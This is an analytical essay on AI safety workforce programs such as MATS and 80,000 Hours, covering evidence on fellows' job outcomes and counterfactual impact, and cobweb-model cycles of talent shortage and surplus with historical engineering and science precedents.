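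The funder also has trouble absorbing new people. Hazell had told Scott that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, because his team had hired four people during or soon after their studies, and they quickly directed a lot of money. But he could take on only so many such junior hires before he needed more experienced managers. Hazell later clarified that grantmakers didn't have to be senior, but that senior people were much scarcer.

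Scott had stopped encouraging suitable friends to apply in response to posts like this one, because organizations kept asking for people and then rejecting thousands of them. Another commenter suggested letting a wider group start with small grants or part-time work, and giving larger budgets to those who did well. Coefficient Giving could then judge people by their grants before hiring them, though its experienced staff would have to find time to review the results.

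## Did people who responded get the intended jobs?

Most people who finish the well-known AI safety fellowships seem to stay in the field. There is much less evidence that they take the jobs employers had trouble filling, or that they would have worked on something else without a fellowship.

### How many trainees work in AI safety?

MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an AI safety organization. In an earlier survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, 78% of respondents said they were working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) or control (limiting the harm they could do if they don't). The survey received replies from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni (MATS, 2024).

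The 78% combines 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers may do valuable work, but they haven't filled an employer's vacancy, so the 49% is more relevant here, though it still includes interns.

Over half of the alumni didn't reply. If none of the non-respondents worked on AI safety, the true share would be 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to answer, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 78%.

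The difference between doing safety work and having a job was larger among the 36 fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension. MATS reported that within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations. 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% hadn't found a job.

MATS (2026) analyzed another alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. It warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful, so the results are closer to an upper bound. Its breakdown by employer is hard to use. Adding up the nine most recent cohorts puts about 95% of 106 respondents at an AI safety organization and about 81% at a leading AI company. Some people on company safety teams could reasonably count as both, but the paper's summary says that 50–80% or more worked at a safety nonprofit or for-profit, so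 at least one of the categories must be very broad.

The largest source on other fellowships is *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, for which Chris Clay, who also wrote about the research filter, compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programs. Clay found that around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, but warned that this figure was rough because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted. He also estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of alumni, since many people don't list a fellowship on LinkedIn.

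Clay found 218 profiles for MATS, whereas The Cognitive Revolution put its total at 446 alumni. The missing people could matter a lot. A commenter suggested that people who had left the field might no longer mention MATS because their new employers wouldn't recognize it. If so, the method would miss many of those who left.

Clay also found that 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterward. The rate was 20% for ERA fellows and 7% for MATS fellows. Kidd thought this was no worse than a student doing several internships. That's reasonable, but someone in a second fellowship is still training and shouldn't count as hired in an employment rate.

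Many programs publish less than this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined the public evidence from 17 programs and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs, a research program, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates got "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

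### Did they fill the jobs employers had named?

No program appears to have published data on whether its alumni took the roles employers had said were hard to fill. "Working on AI safety" includes both first-year research engineers and research directors, and Clay's finding that most of those in the field work at nonprofits doesn't distinguish between these roles either.

MATS's first alumni survey also can't show whether favoring Iterators in response to employers produced the hires those employers wanted. Everyone eligible for the survey had finished the program by summer 2023, before MATS began its employer interviews. Later cohorts could show this, but only if someone records which alumni were hired as Iterators, Amplifiers or Connectors, and by what kind of organization.

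Employers' answers would also need more detail, because MATS's synthesis of its latest interviews doesn't list vacancies that could be compared with later hires. 80,000 Hours reported in 2020 that several operations hiring rounds had succeeded, but gave no figures.

The closest evidence on whether people got the intended jobs comes from headhunting, because it starts with a job that an employer has described. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that its headhunters had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In its latest quarter, it ran 187 searches for 79 organizations. An AI system drew up a first list from more than 16,000 candidates, and a person then refined the list.

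These placements are good evidence that people took jobs that employers wanted to fill, but not that the jobs were among those short of candidates. Employers can also use a headhunter for jobs that would attract plenty of applicants. Thomas-Walters notes that 80,000 Hours' account of its headhunting describes 15 cases where the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Even in those cases, the employer might have found another good candidate.

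### Would they have entered the field anyway?

MATS estimates its counterfactual impact by asking alumni what difference the program made. In the 2024 survey, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Another 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The 78% is limited evidence that MATS changed fellows' careers, because the question was about publications and because someone who thinks there's a 20% chance that MATS was necessary can truthfully answer "possibly". When MATS asked about progress through hiring rounds, 8% said the program hadn't contributed, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognize. Fellows who gained skills or credentials might still have found similar jobs without MATS.

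Thomas-Walters pointed to another result, that 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research by some other route. MATS may therefore be taking credit for selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. The concern is fair, but the stipend answer is ambiguous evidence for it, since an applicant might be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way into the field.

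Kidd argued that without a program like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub, and hope that a mentor answered their emails. At the time, MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, and he said many of those it rejected were proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. If he's right, MATS makes a large difference to the people it admits. MATS could test his claim by finding out what happened to the people it rejected.

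Some individual accounts are more convincing than the percentages. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the safety organization he leads, wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Founders know a lot about how their organizations began, and a new organization creates jobs for other people. But these are a program's best cases, and so a poor guide to what it did for a typical fellow.

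Tracking people before and after a course reduces reliance on memory. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that 18 of 342 participants, or 5%, were working on AI safety when they were accepted. The course's organizers later searched participants' profiles, websites and posts for signs of safety work. However, people who apply for such a course are already interested in the field, and some would have entered it anyway. The course received 450 applications, so BlueDot could also have looked up the roughly 108 people who didn't get an offer.

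None of the 17 programs Thomas-Walters examined had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any similar group. She also pointed out that knowing what the trainee would have done otherwise is not enough, because the employer might have hired someone equally good, which is especially likely for jobs with many strong applicants. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, an analysis of career changes, makes the same point about highly contested roles.

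Even if a program adds nobody to the field, it may get people into jobs sooner or save employers the work of finding and testing candidates. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with getting them a reference from a mentor. A stronger résumé and a reference help an employer choose between applicants, which matters when experienced staff have little time for hiring.

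### How 80,000 Hours overstated its effect

Some direct evidence suggests that these self-reports can be misleading. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described career changes that it believed it had caused. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people who had made the most valuable changes more detailed questions about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for it than the review had claimed.

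Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had half as much impact on the career changes it tracked as the evaluation had reported. 80,000 Hours then reexamined its records and found that five changes in its top categories no longer met its standard. It called this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too optimistic about how easily it could change someone's long-term career direction, especially if the person already had ties to EA. Friends, local groups or other organizations might have led that person to the same job. 80,000 Hours had also miscalculated the benefit of getting people into a job earlier, because it hadn't properly allowed for the skills and credentials they would have gained in the meantime.

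In 2019, 80,000 Hours devoted about one full-time staff member's work to new ways to evaluate career changes. It began investigating the most valuable cases in more depth and drafted a template with questions about what else had influenced the person and what would otherwise have happened. It also no longer treated it as sufficient evidence when someone said that 80,000 Hours had changed their career.

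Cotra's factor of two concerns one organization's evaluation, so it isn't a general correction for other programs. Even the more detailed answers were people's guesses about what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. But the same people gave 80,000 Hours less credit when questioned more closely, which is a good reason to distrust a single survey question about counterfactual effects. In a later review, 80,000 Hours still found these effects hard to measure and said it didn't put much weight on its estimates.

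### Experienced people who answered the call

Employers have most consistently asked for experienced people, and some have responded. The two interviewers who had asked employers about generalists in 2026 later spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and to 7 people who lead organizations or help match candidates with jobs. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and operations. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

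At least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. In another case, the final interviewer hadn't seen the candidate's earlier submission. Three people received a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship, while for seven, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five began building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it.

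Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One, with ten years of experience in product development, was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional ability. Those questions put experienced outsiders at a disadvantage even if they have the skills employers say are scarce.

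Employers also found hiring difficult. One received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Another typically found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to advance immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of capable applicants. But a third found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Employers may therefore be partly right to be cautious about outside experience.

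These interviews are good evidence that some experienced professionals who respond to the call get stuck, and of where they get stuck, but they can't show how often such people succeed. Most of the 18 came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, which was about problems in hiring, so people who had a frustrating job search were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had completed the career change from those still attempting it.

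*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests seeking out promising mid-career people instead of waiting for them to apply. This would spare candidates some wasted effort, but would work best if the person approaching them already knew of an employer with a suitable vacancy.

### From 80 jobs to 15 intended hires

A fellowship's employment rate can be much higher than the share of its participants who took the intended jobs because of it. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 later work in AI safety, 30 of them in the role that employers had said was scarce. If half of those 30 would have entered that role anyway, the fellowship added 15 of the intended hires.

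The 80 is roughly in line with what MATS and Clay report, although their figures include people without an employer. The 30 and the half are invented, because nobody has published the data needed to estimate them. If 10 people were in the scarce role and 80% of them would have entered it anyway, the fellowship would have added 2 people. If 50 were in the role and 20% would have entered it anyway, it would have added 40. The employment rate would be 80% in all three cases.

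Kidd was asking donors to give $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow, so 100 fellows would cost $4.08 million. Donors would pay $51,000 for each person employed in the field, but $272,000 for each additional intended hire in the first version of the example.

Some of the other 85 people may still do excellent work for the field in jobs that no employer had listed as scarce. If the 15 who would have entered the role anyway did so six months sooner, the fellowship would have added a total of 7.5 years of work. A funder could reasonably pay for that, but should know that it's paying for people to start sooner.

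### A study that could replace the guesses

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants whom a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Selection is too imprecise to separate such applicants reliably, so the two groups should be similar apart from the fellowship. Researchers could check public profiles to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. They could do this for past cohorts if they had a legal basis for using old applications.

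MATS's selection process could allow such a comparison. In its summer 2026 round, each mentor or group of mentors ranked its applicants, and MATS made offers to those at the top and put lower-ranked applicants on a waitlist. For each mentor or group, researchers could compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got an offer with the highest-ranked who didn't.

To supply the missing numbers in the example, the study would also have to record which job each person got. Before looking at outcomes, the researchers would ask employers which jobs were hardest to fill and what level of experience each required. Someone who didn't know which applicants had been accepted would then decide whether each person's job was on that list. If 30% of fellows and 15% of near misses had such jobs, the best estimate would be that half of the fellows in those jobs would have got one anyway.

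A study would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting that difference. Few programs have that many applicants close to the cutoff, so several would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship. The comparison would then measure what one program adds beyond the next-best option, which is useful to its funder but understates the effect of fellowships as a whole.

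Someone with experience at ML4Good raised a different objection in the discussion of the proposal. They expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the study would miss those three because they are far from the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a job without help. Both could be right, so the result would be more useful for deciding whether to add places than for deciding whether a program should exist.

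Another participant suggested assigning some places at random among the best applicants, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste their time when there may be only a few years left before AGI. This is a serious objection to random assignment, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail several times. Publishing even parts of those evaluations would help, though a funder's evaluation isn't a substitute for a comparison group.

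The study would still need to find out whether the employer could have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the chosen candidate hadn't applied. Their answers would also be guesses, but they would have just compared the candidates. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the proposal and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

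## Did acting on the surveys feed cycles of shortage and surplus?

Programs that respond to a shortage can train too many people even if each program teaches the right skill, because participants finish long after employers reported the need. Some labor economists who have studied this delay in engineering and science think it causes repeated swings between shortage and surplus.

### The cobweb model

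Suppose demand for engineers suddenly rises, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. New engineers take about four years to train, so at first employers can only compete for the existing ones. Salaries go up, employers complain of a shortage, and more students choose engineering. Four years later these students graduate, salaries fall, and people start talking about a glut. Enrollment then drops, which leads to another shortage four years after that. Economists call this the cobweb model because of the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) traces it to Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

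Engineering enrollment did swing widely. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. First-year enrollment fell to about 30,000 after 1948, rose to about 80,000 in the 1950s, dipped, and returned to 80,000 in the mid-1960s. It fell again in the early 1970s and climbed to a new peak in 1982. Research spending and engineers' relative salaries helped explain these changes, but the number of young people did not. In Freeman's model, a large graduating class also led to a smaller intake the next year. Syverson suggested that students were reacting more to the number of job openings than to salaries. If so, the model could also apply to AI safety, where newcomers learn of shortages more from career advisers than from rising pay.

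The cobweb model assumes that students judge a career by today's conditions, and some economists doubt this. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the American data reasonably well. In an earlier version of their work, described in the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), fewer students entered engineering when many others were already enrolled, which should make swings between shortage and surplus smaller than the cobweb model predicts. It's hard to tell from historical data which is right, because *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that the two kinds of model fit the data almost equally well, though they gave very different results in simulations.

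80,000 Hours has explained the cobweb model to its readers. In *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, it advised them to average a profession's earnings over many years instead of relying on current salaries. Readers of talent-needs surveys can't do the same, because the surveys began only in 2016 and their questions kept changing.

### How two surveys can count the same gap twice

Suppose AI safety employers always want 100 people in a certain role and start with 60, none of whom leave. In each round, a survey measures the shortfall, and programs admit 80% of that number. Trainees start work two rounds after admission and don't leave either.

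The first survey finds a shortage of 40 people, so programs admit 32. These trainees are still in training when the second survey finds the same shortage, so programs admit another 32. When the first cohort starts work, the shortage falls to 8 and programs admit 6.4 more people. The workforce eventually reaches about 130, or 30 more than employers want.

Now suppose programs subtract the people already in training before deciding how many to admit. At the second survey, the shortage is 40 people and 32 are in training, which leaves a gap of 8, so programs admit 6.4 people instead of 32.

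| Round | Workforce, ignoring trainees | Admitted | Workforce, subtracting trainees | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 32 | 60 | 32 |
| 2 | 60 | 32 | 60 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 92 | 6.4 | 92 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 124 | 0 | 98.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 130.4 | 0 | 99.7 | 0.1 |

Both surveys in this example are accurate, since employers lack 40 people each time. The surplus comes from treating all 40 jobs as available when 32 people are already preparing for them. This can happen even when each program seems cautious. If ten programs each admitted enough people to fill 8% of the reported gap, together they would admit enough to fill 80% of it.

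Programs could also avoid the surplus by responding more slowly. If they ignored trainees but never admitted more than a quarter of the reported gap, the workforce would approach 100 without exceeding it, but would be only 80 in round 4, compared with 98.4 if programs subtracted trainees from the gap. Subtracting trainees is therefore better than responding slowly, as long as someone knows how many trainees there are.

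The example produces one surplus but not a cycle. The shortage returns only if people leave or employers want more of them. Suppose 10% of the workforce leaves each round after the peak of 130. Employers have enough people for two more rounds, so programs admit nobody. When a gap appears, the next trainees won't be ready for another two rounds, and the workforce falls to about 81 before it starts to recover.

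Growth in demand can also prevent the surplus. If employers wanted 130 people by the time the last cohort arrived, all of them could find jobs. Syverson made the same point about engineers, noting that a large graduating class doesn't cause a glut if demand grows fast enough to absorb it.

### The forecast shortage of American scientists

In the late 1980s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) predicted that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2006. According to The Scientist, the analyst behind the figure noted that the college-age population was shrinking and assumed that the same share of students would keep earning science and engineering degrees. He then used the record number of graduates in 1984–86 to represent future demand. The "shortfall" was therefore a predicted drop in graduates from those record years, and wasn't based on how many people employers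 planned to hire.

The shortage never came, and in 1994 an expert panel said that many fields had a surplus of trained workers (West, 1994, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). Begley reported in *No Ph.D.s Need Apply* that 12.4% of new mathematics PhDs had no job after graduating, up from 4% in 1981, and that 12% of new physics PhDs were unemployed. One permanent-track job at Amherst College drew more than 800 applications. About a dozen leading physics departments planned to cut admissions by roughly a quarter, and Cornell planned to take 19 students instead of the usual 40.

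The forecast probably didn't cause most of the glut, though the pattern looks like a cobweb. The number of science doctorates reached a record in 1992, only about five years after talk of a shortage began, so many of those graduates must have enrolled before the talk started or very soon after. The National Research Council put more weight on events the forecasters hadn't anticipated: a recession, the end of the Cold War, and a law that let professors postpone retirement. The models also left out how labor markets adjust, such as through changes in pay, immigration, and people moving between fields. Still, the council thought that many people who had started graduate school expecting plentiful jobs were "sorely disappointed".

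Richard Atkinson, a former NSF director, had published a separate forecast of a shortage of PhDs. In *The Numbers Game and Graduate Education* (1996), he pointed out that his forecast hadn't shown a significant shortage until the late 1990s. He had also assumed that the number of foreign doctoral students would stay constant, but it grew, and more of them stayed in the country. He denied that there was a general surplus, because electrical engineers and computer scientists had plenty of jobs while physicists and mechanical engineers did not. He was defending his own work, but this variation between disciplines is a good reason to distrust any single number for a whole field's "talent gap".

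The demographer Michael Teitelbaum reports that NSF's own workforce experts had been very skeptical of the predictions, which later led to a congressional investigation. His 2014 book *Falling Behind?* describes five episodes since the Second World War in which alarm about a shortage led to rapid growth and then a bust. *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* (Ivanchev, 2019), a review of the book, says each episode lasted one to two decades. The people raising the alarm often had something to gain, such as research funding or a larger supply of workers.

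The episode most relevant to AI safety may be the doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003. The new money attracted so many doctoral students, postdocs and grant applications that there wasn't enough for all of them once the growth stopped. *Scientific booms and busts* (Harris, 2014) reports that by 2012, an applicant for a major grant had a significantly worse chance than before the doubling began. This could happen without anyone misreading a survey, because the funding created temporary positions for trainees, who later needed permanent ones.

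### Web developers and philosophers

Talent-needs surveys can produce a cobweb cycle of shortage and surplus only if enough people act on them. Some evidence suggests that enough people can in a market this small. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that nine people who had changed their plans took jobs at EA organizations or in global priorities research that year, and probably wouldn't have otherwise. Even if the true figure was half that, as Cotra later found for other career changes 80,000 Hours had claimed, it would matter in a market with a few dozen hires a year.

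Web development seems at first to fit the cobweb model well. In 2016, seven of 16 organizations wanted web developers. In 2018, web development got only six votes as a need of respondents' own organizations and none as a need of EA as a whole, which put it near the bottom of the list.

Web development's fall was probably smaller than the rankings suggest. The 2018 survey had many more options, covered the next five years instead of current hiring, and allowed several people to answer for one organization. Web development also did worst in the EA-wide column, which didn't exist in 2016. In votes on what respondents' own organizations needed, it ranked ahead of software development, communications and five other skills.

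80,000 Hours had discouraged readers from becoming software engineers because EA already seemed to have so many. Then, in September 2016, *Is the community short of software engineers after all?* reported that five organizations, including 80,000 Hours, were struggling to hire them. It asked engineers with more than two years' experience to get in touch. Nobody published how many did, so we can't tell whether this appeal and the survey filled the jobs.

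The timing is compatible with a cobweb cycle, since someone can learn basic web development in a few months. One person who finished a web development course in 2018 and attended an EA conference in London found very few suitable jobs. Another participant told them, "There are only so many EA orgs for which websites must be built." As this remark suggests, the need may simply have disappeared after a handful of hires, because most of these organizations were tiny and needed one or two developers.

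Afterward, there were signs of both surplus and shortage. *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (jefftk, January 2019) reported that EA had many programmers who wanted more useful work, while programming jobs stayed open for a long time. In its survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30% were interested in switching and another 40% might be. Its possible explanations included location, pay, and a lack of experience. 80,000 Hours had trouble finding experienced EA engineers in 2016, when its choice seemed to be between experienced engineers from outside EA and EA members with less than a year of experience, so more beginners wouldn't have helped much.

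Demand had risen again by spring 2022, when the person who had found so few jobs in 2018 counted 115 technical vacancies for *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, which attributed part of the increase to funding. They also estimated that more than 800 professionals in EA had software skills. There is no sign that the number of programmers had fallen, which is how the cobweb model would explain the new vacancies.

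Philosophers fit the cobweb model even less well. They came last in the 2017 and 2018 surveys, and 80,000 Hours blamed a "glut of philosophy graduates" in the community. But no survey had shown a shortage of philosophers, so the glut can't have been a response to a reported shortage. EA grew partly out of academic philosophy and attracted philosophy students from the beginning. Demand also stayed low, and in 2024 philosophical training was still rated much lower than leadership or policy expertise. In a cobweb cycle, the surplus would have driven people away until employers wanted philosophers again.

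### Operations staff and junior researchers

Operations comes closest to a complete cycle, with a shortage in 2018, easier hiring by 2020 and another shortage by 2022. Two years is long enough to train for a junior job, but growing organizations' need for senior staff explains the second shortage better than a lack of new entrants does.

A surplus currently seems most likely in junior research. The 2,000–2,500 people projected to finish research fellowships in 2026 could outnumber the jobs available. If the field has 3,000 researchers and grows by 25% a year, as Kidd estimated in 2025, it adds roughly 750 research jobs a year. Even counting the jobs vacated by people who leave, there would be far fewer openings than fellows.

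The calculation exaggerates the problem, because some people attend two programs in a year, some are still students, and others go into policy or start organizations. The field may also be growing faster now than in 2025. But the trend is still worrying. If the field kept growing at its 2025 rate and applications to MATS kept growing by 80% a year, MATS would receive nearly six times as many applications after three years, while the field would be only about twice as large.

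Fellowships last only a few months, so programs could quickly correct a surplus that came only from fellowships by admitting fewer people. The longer delay comes from the years many applicants first spend on a degree or on learning to do research. A student who chose a machine learning doctorate because of advice in 2022 might only now be looking for a job.

There is no evidence yet of the next stage, in which newcomers give up and employers run short of juniors again. Because employers lack supervisors, the number of trainees waiting for jobs can grow even while employers want more research done. The simple cobweb model doesn't allow for this.

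### Sudden changes in funding

Funding explains the timing of the reported shortages better than earlier surveys do. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had begun entering its priority areas in 2014, and that demand for certain key positions then rose faster than people could become qualified to fill them. The founding of NASA was the same kind of shock in the engineering example. The surveys that began in 2016 recorded the effects of the new funding.

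The next big change was the rise and fall of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. The count of 115 technical jobs, published in spring 2022, included a prediction that vacancies would increase because the FTX Foundation planned to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX collapsed that November. A year after the count, a commenter found 62 software and information security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, 45 of them in AI.

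The apparent sharp fall between the two counts is weak evidence of how much the collapse reduced hiring. The commenter searched only one job board and left out jobs listed mainly for career development, some of which the original count had included. The counts also covered different types of work. Retraining on the strength of the 2022 vacancies would still have been risky, because one donor's bankruptcy could change employers' plans within months, and survey questions about skills would not have revealed that risk.

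Funding is growing again, with about $1 billion in AI grants expected from Coefficient Giving alone in 2026. That could create enough jobs for the fellows now finishing, and earlier programs would then seem to have planned well even if they ignored one another's trainees. The money could also make a later surplus worse, because funders can add 100 fellowship places much faster than employers can find managers for 100 new staff.

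The National Research Council noticed a similar problem with doctoral students. Professors need students to work on their research grants, so more grants can mean more students, whether or not anyone will hire them later. In AI safety, mentors want fellows to help with projects, and funders like programs that can expand. Both can be good reasons to add places, but they aren't evidence that there will be jobs afterward.

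### What happens when AI does junior research work?

Automation could permanently reduce demand for junior researchers. By late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies were telling MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that AI agents were starting to build entire features on their own. AI has improved quickly since then, so demand for junior technical work now seems likely to fall sooner than the two to five years employers expected.

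Someone starting a doctorate today would probably finish near the end of that period or after it. If research assistants are no longer in demand by then, a 2025 survey will have misled anyone who relied on it to choose their training, even though it was accurate when it came out. This would cause a surplus even if training programs didn't overreact.

The effect on total hiring is less clear. Cheaper experiments could make people with good research judgment more valuable, as most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected. But junior researchers usually develop that judgment by doing research. If AI takes over the work that beginners learn from, employers could later face a shortage of senior researchers even while many juniors are looking for jobs. To avoid this, employers would have to pay some people to learn even when AI could do the task more cheaply.

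### Is it a cycle or a series of different shortages?

The changing survey results could have a more benign explanation. An organization that hires enough researchers may then need a manager, and after that someone to run recruitment. Each new shortage would be a sign that the last hires had worked out. This fits web development fairly well, because an organization that has built its website can move on to other problems.

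The idea of a cycle of shortage and surplus doesn't fit management as well. Managers were already among the most wanted people in 2016, and employers have kept asking for them. Hiring more junior researchers may have made this shortage worse, but the shortage was already known. Because employers have reported the same need for ten years, it is better evidence that programs haven't been supplying the right people than that the field keeps solving one problem and moving on to the next.

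Telling these explanations apart would require tracking vacancies, qualified applicants, time to hire, and people in training separately for each role. In a cobweb cycle, qualified applicants per vacancy should rise when a large group of trainees finishes. Fewer people should then enter training, and the shortage should return even if employers want no more staff than before. If filling one gap exposes another, most trainees should get the jobs they trained for, and new vacancies should appear in roles that support those jobs. A funding shock should suddenly increase vacancies across many roles at about the same time, with little change in the number of trainees at first.

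Nobody has published all of this for any role in AI safety. On the available evidence, funding changes and a mismatch in experience explain what happened in web development and operations better than a cobweb cycle of shortage and surplus does. Junior research could still develop such a cycle, because many programs are expanding at once without a shared count of trainees.

### Could better surveys prevent a surplus?

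In 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to solve the timing problem by asking about the next five years instead of current vacancies. The answers were a poor guide to at least one part of the job market. Web and software development both ranked near the bottom, yet less than four years later someone counted 115 technical vacancies. The comparison is inexact because that count included data science, product management and some jobs outside EA organizations. The respondents had no way of knowing how much funding would grow.

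Long-term forecasts of specialist labor markets are usually unreliable. One economist told the National Research Council that they depend on at least ten outside factors, and that only two or three of these, mostly related to the age of the population, can be predicted well for decades. It would be more useful to ask employers whom they would hire under different conditions, such as if their budget doubled, if it fell by half, or if AI could run most of their experiments. A skill that employers would want in all three cases is a safer choice for someone who needs years to learn it.

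Publishing the number of applicants per hire would help people judge their current chances. The figures should be broken down by seniority, with qualified applicants counted separately. But they describe only the present, as salaries do in the cobweb model. If a low ratio this year attracts thousands of people, the ratio may be high by the time they finish training, so the figures are most useful to someone who could apply immediately.

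Counting trainees deals with the cause of the surplus more directly. Each program would report how many people it was training for each role and when they would finish. Survey organizers could publish the totals next to employers' answers. They would need to adjust for people who attend several programs or never look for a job in the field. If only half of the 32 trainees in the example were likely to become qualified, programs should subtract 16 from the gap instead of 32.

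Coefficient Giving is in a good position to organize such a count because it funds so many of the programs. It could require the numbers as a condition of its grants and use them when deciding how many places to support. Teitelbaum's advice to expand gradually would also help, though moving slowly does harm if the field urgently needs people. Quickly recruiting experienced professionals would be better, because they need less training. The National Academy of Engineering found that skilled immigration similarly made the swings in engineering smaller, because employers could bring in trained people within about a year instead of waiting four years for graduates.

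Somebody also needs to check whether old survey answers were right. MATS hasn't formally done this for its 2024 findings. The forecast period in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey ended in June 2023. To score those forecasts, a researcher could compare the skills each organization said it would need with the people it later hired and the jobs it advertised but couldn't fill. Hires alone would mislead, because an organization may have hired nobody with the scarcest skills.

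After the NSF forecasts failed, a committee recommended studying past forecasts and keeping data collection separate from forecasting. In the National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations*, it also advised NSF to stop issuing official forecasts, partly because people might suspect that predictions of a shortage were tied to the agency's funding. MATS and 80,000 Hours have a similar conflict of interest when they survey employers. They could still collect the answers, since employers know and trust them, but an outside researcher should score them. Because the published surveys are mostly anonymous, employers would have to agree to let that researcher see which answers were theirs.
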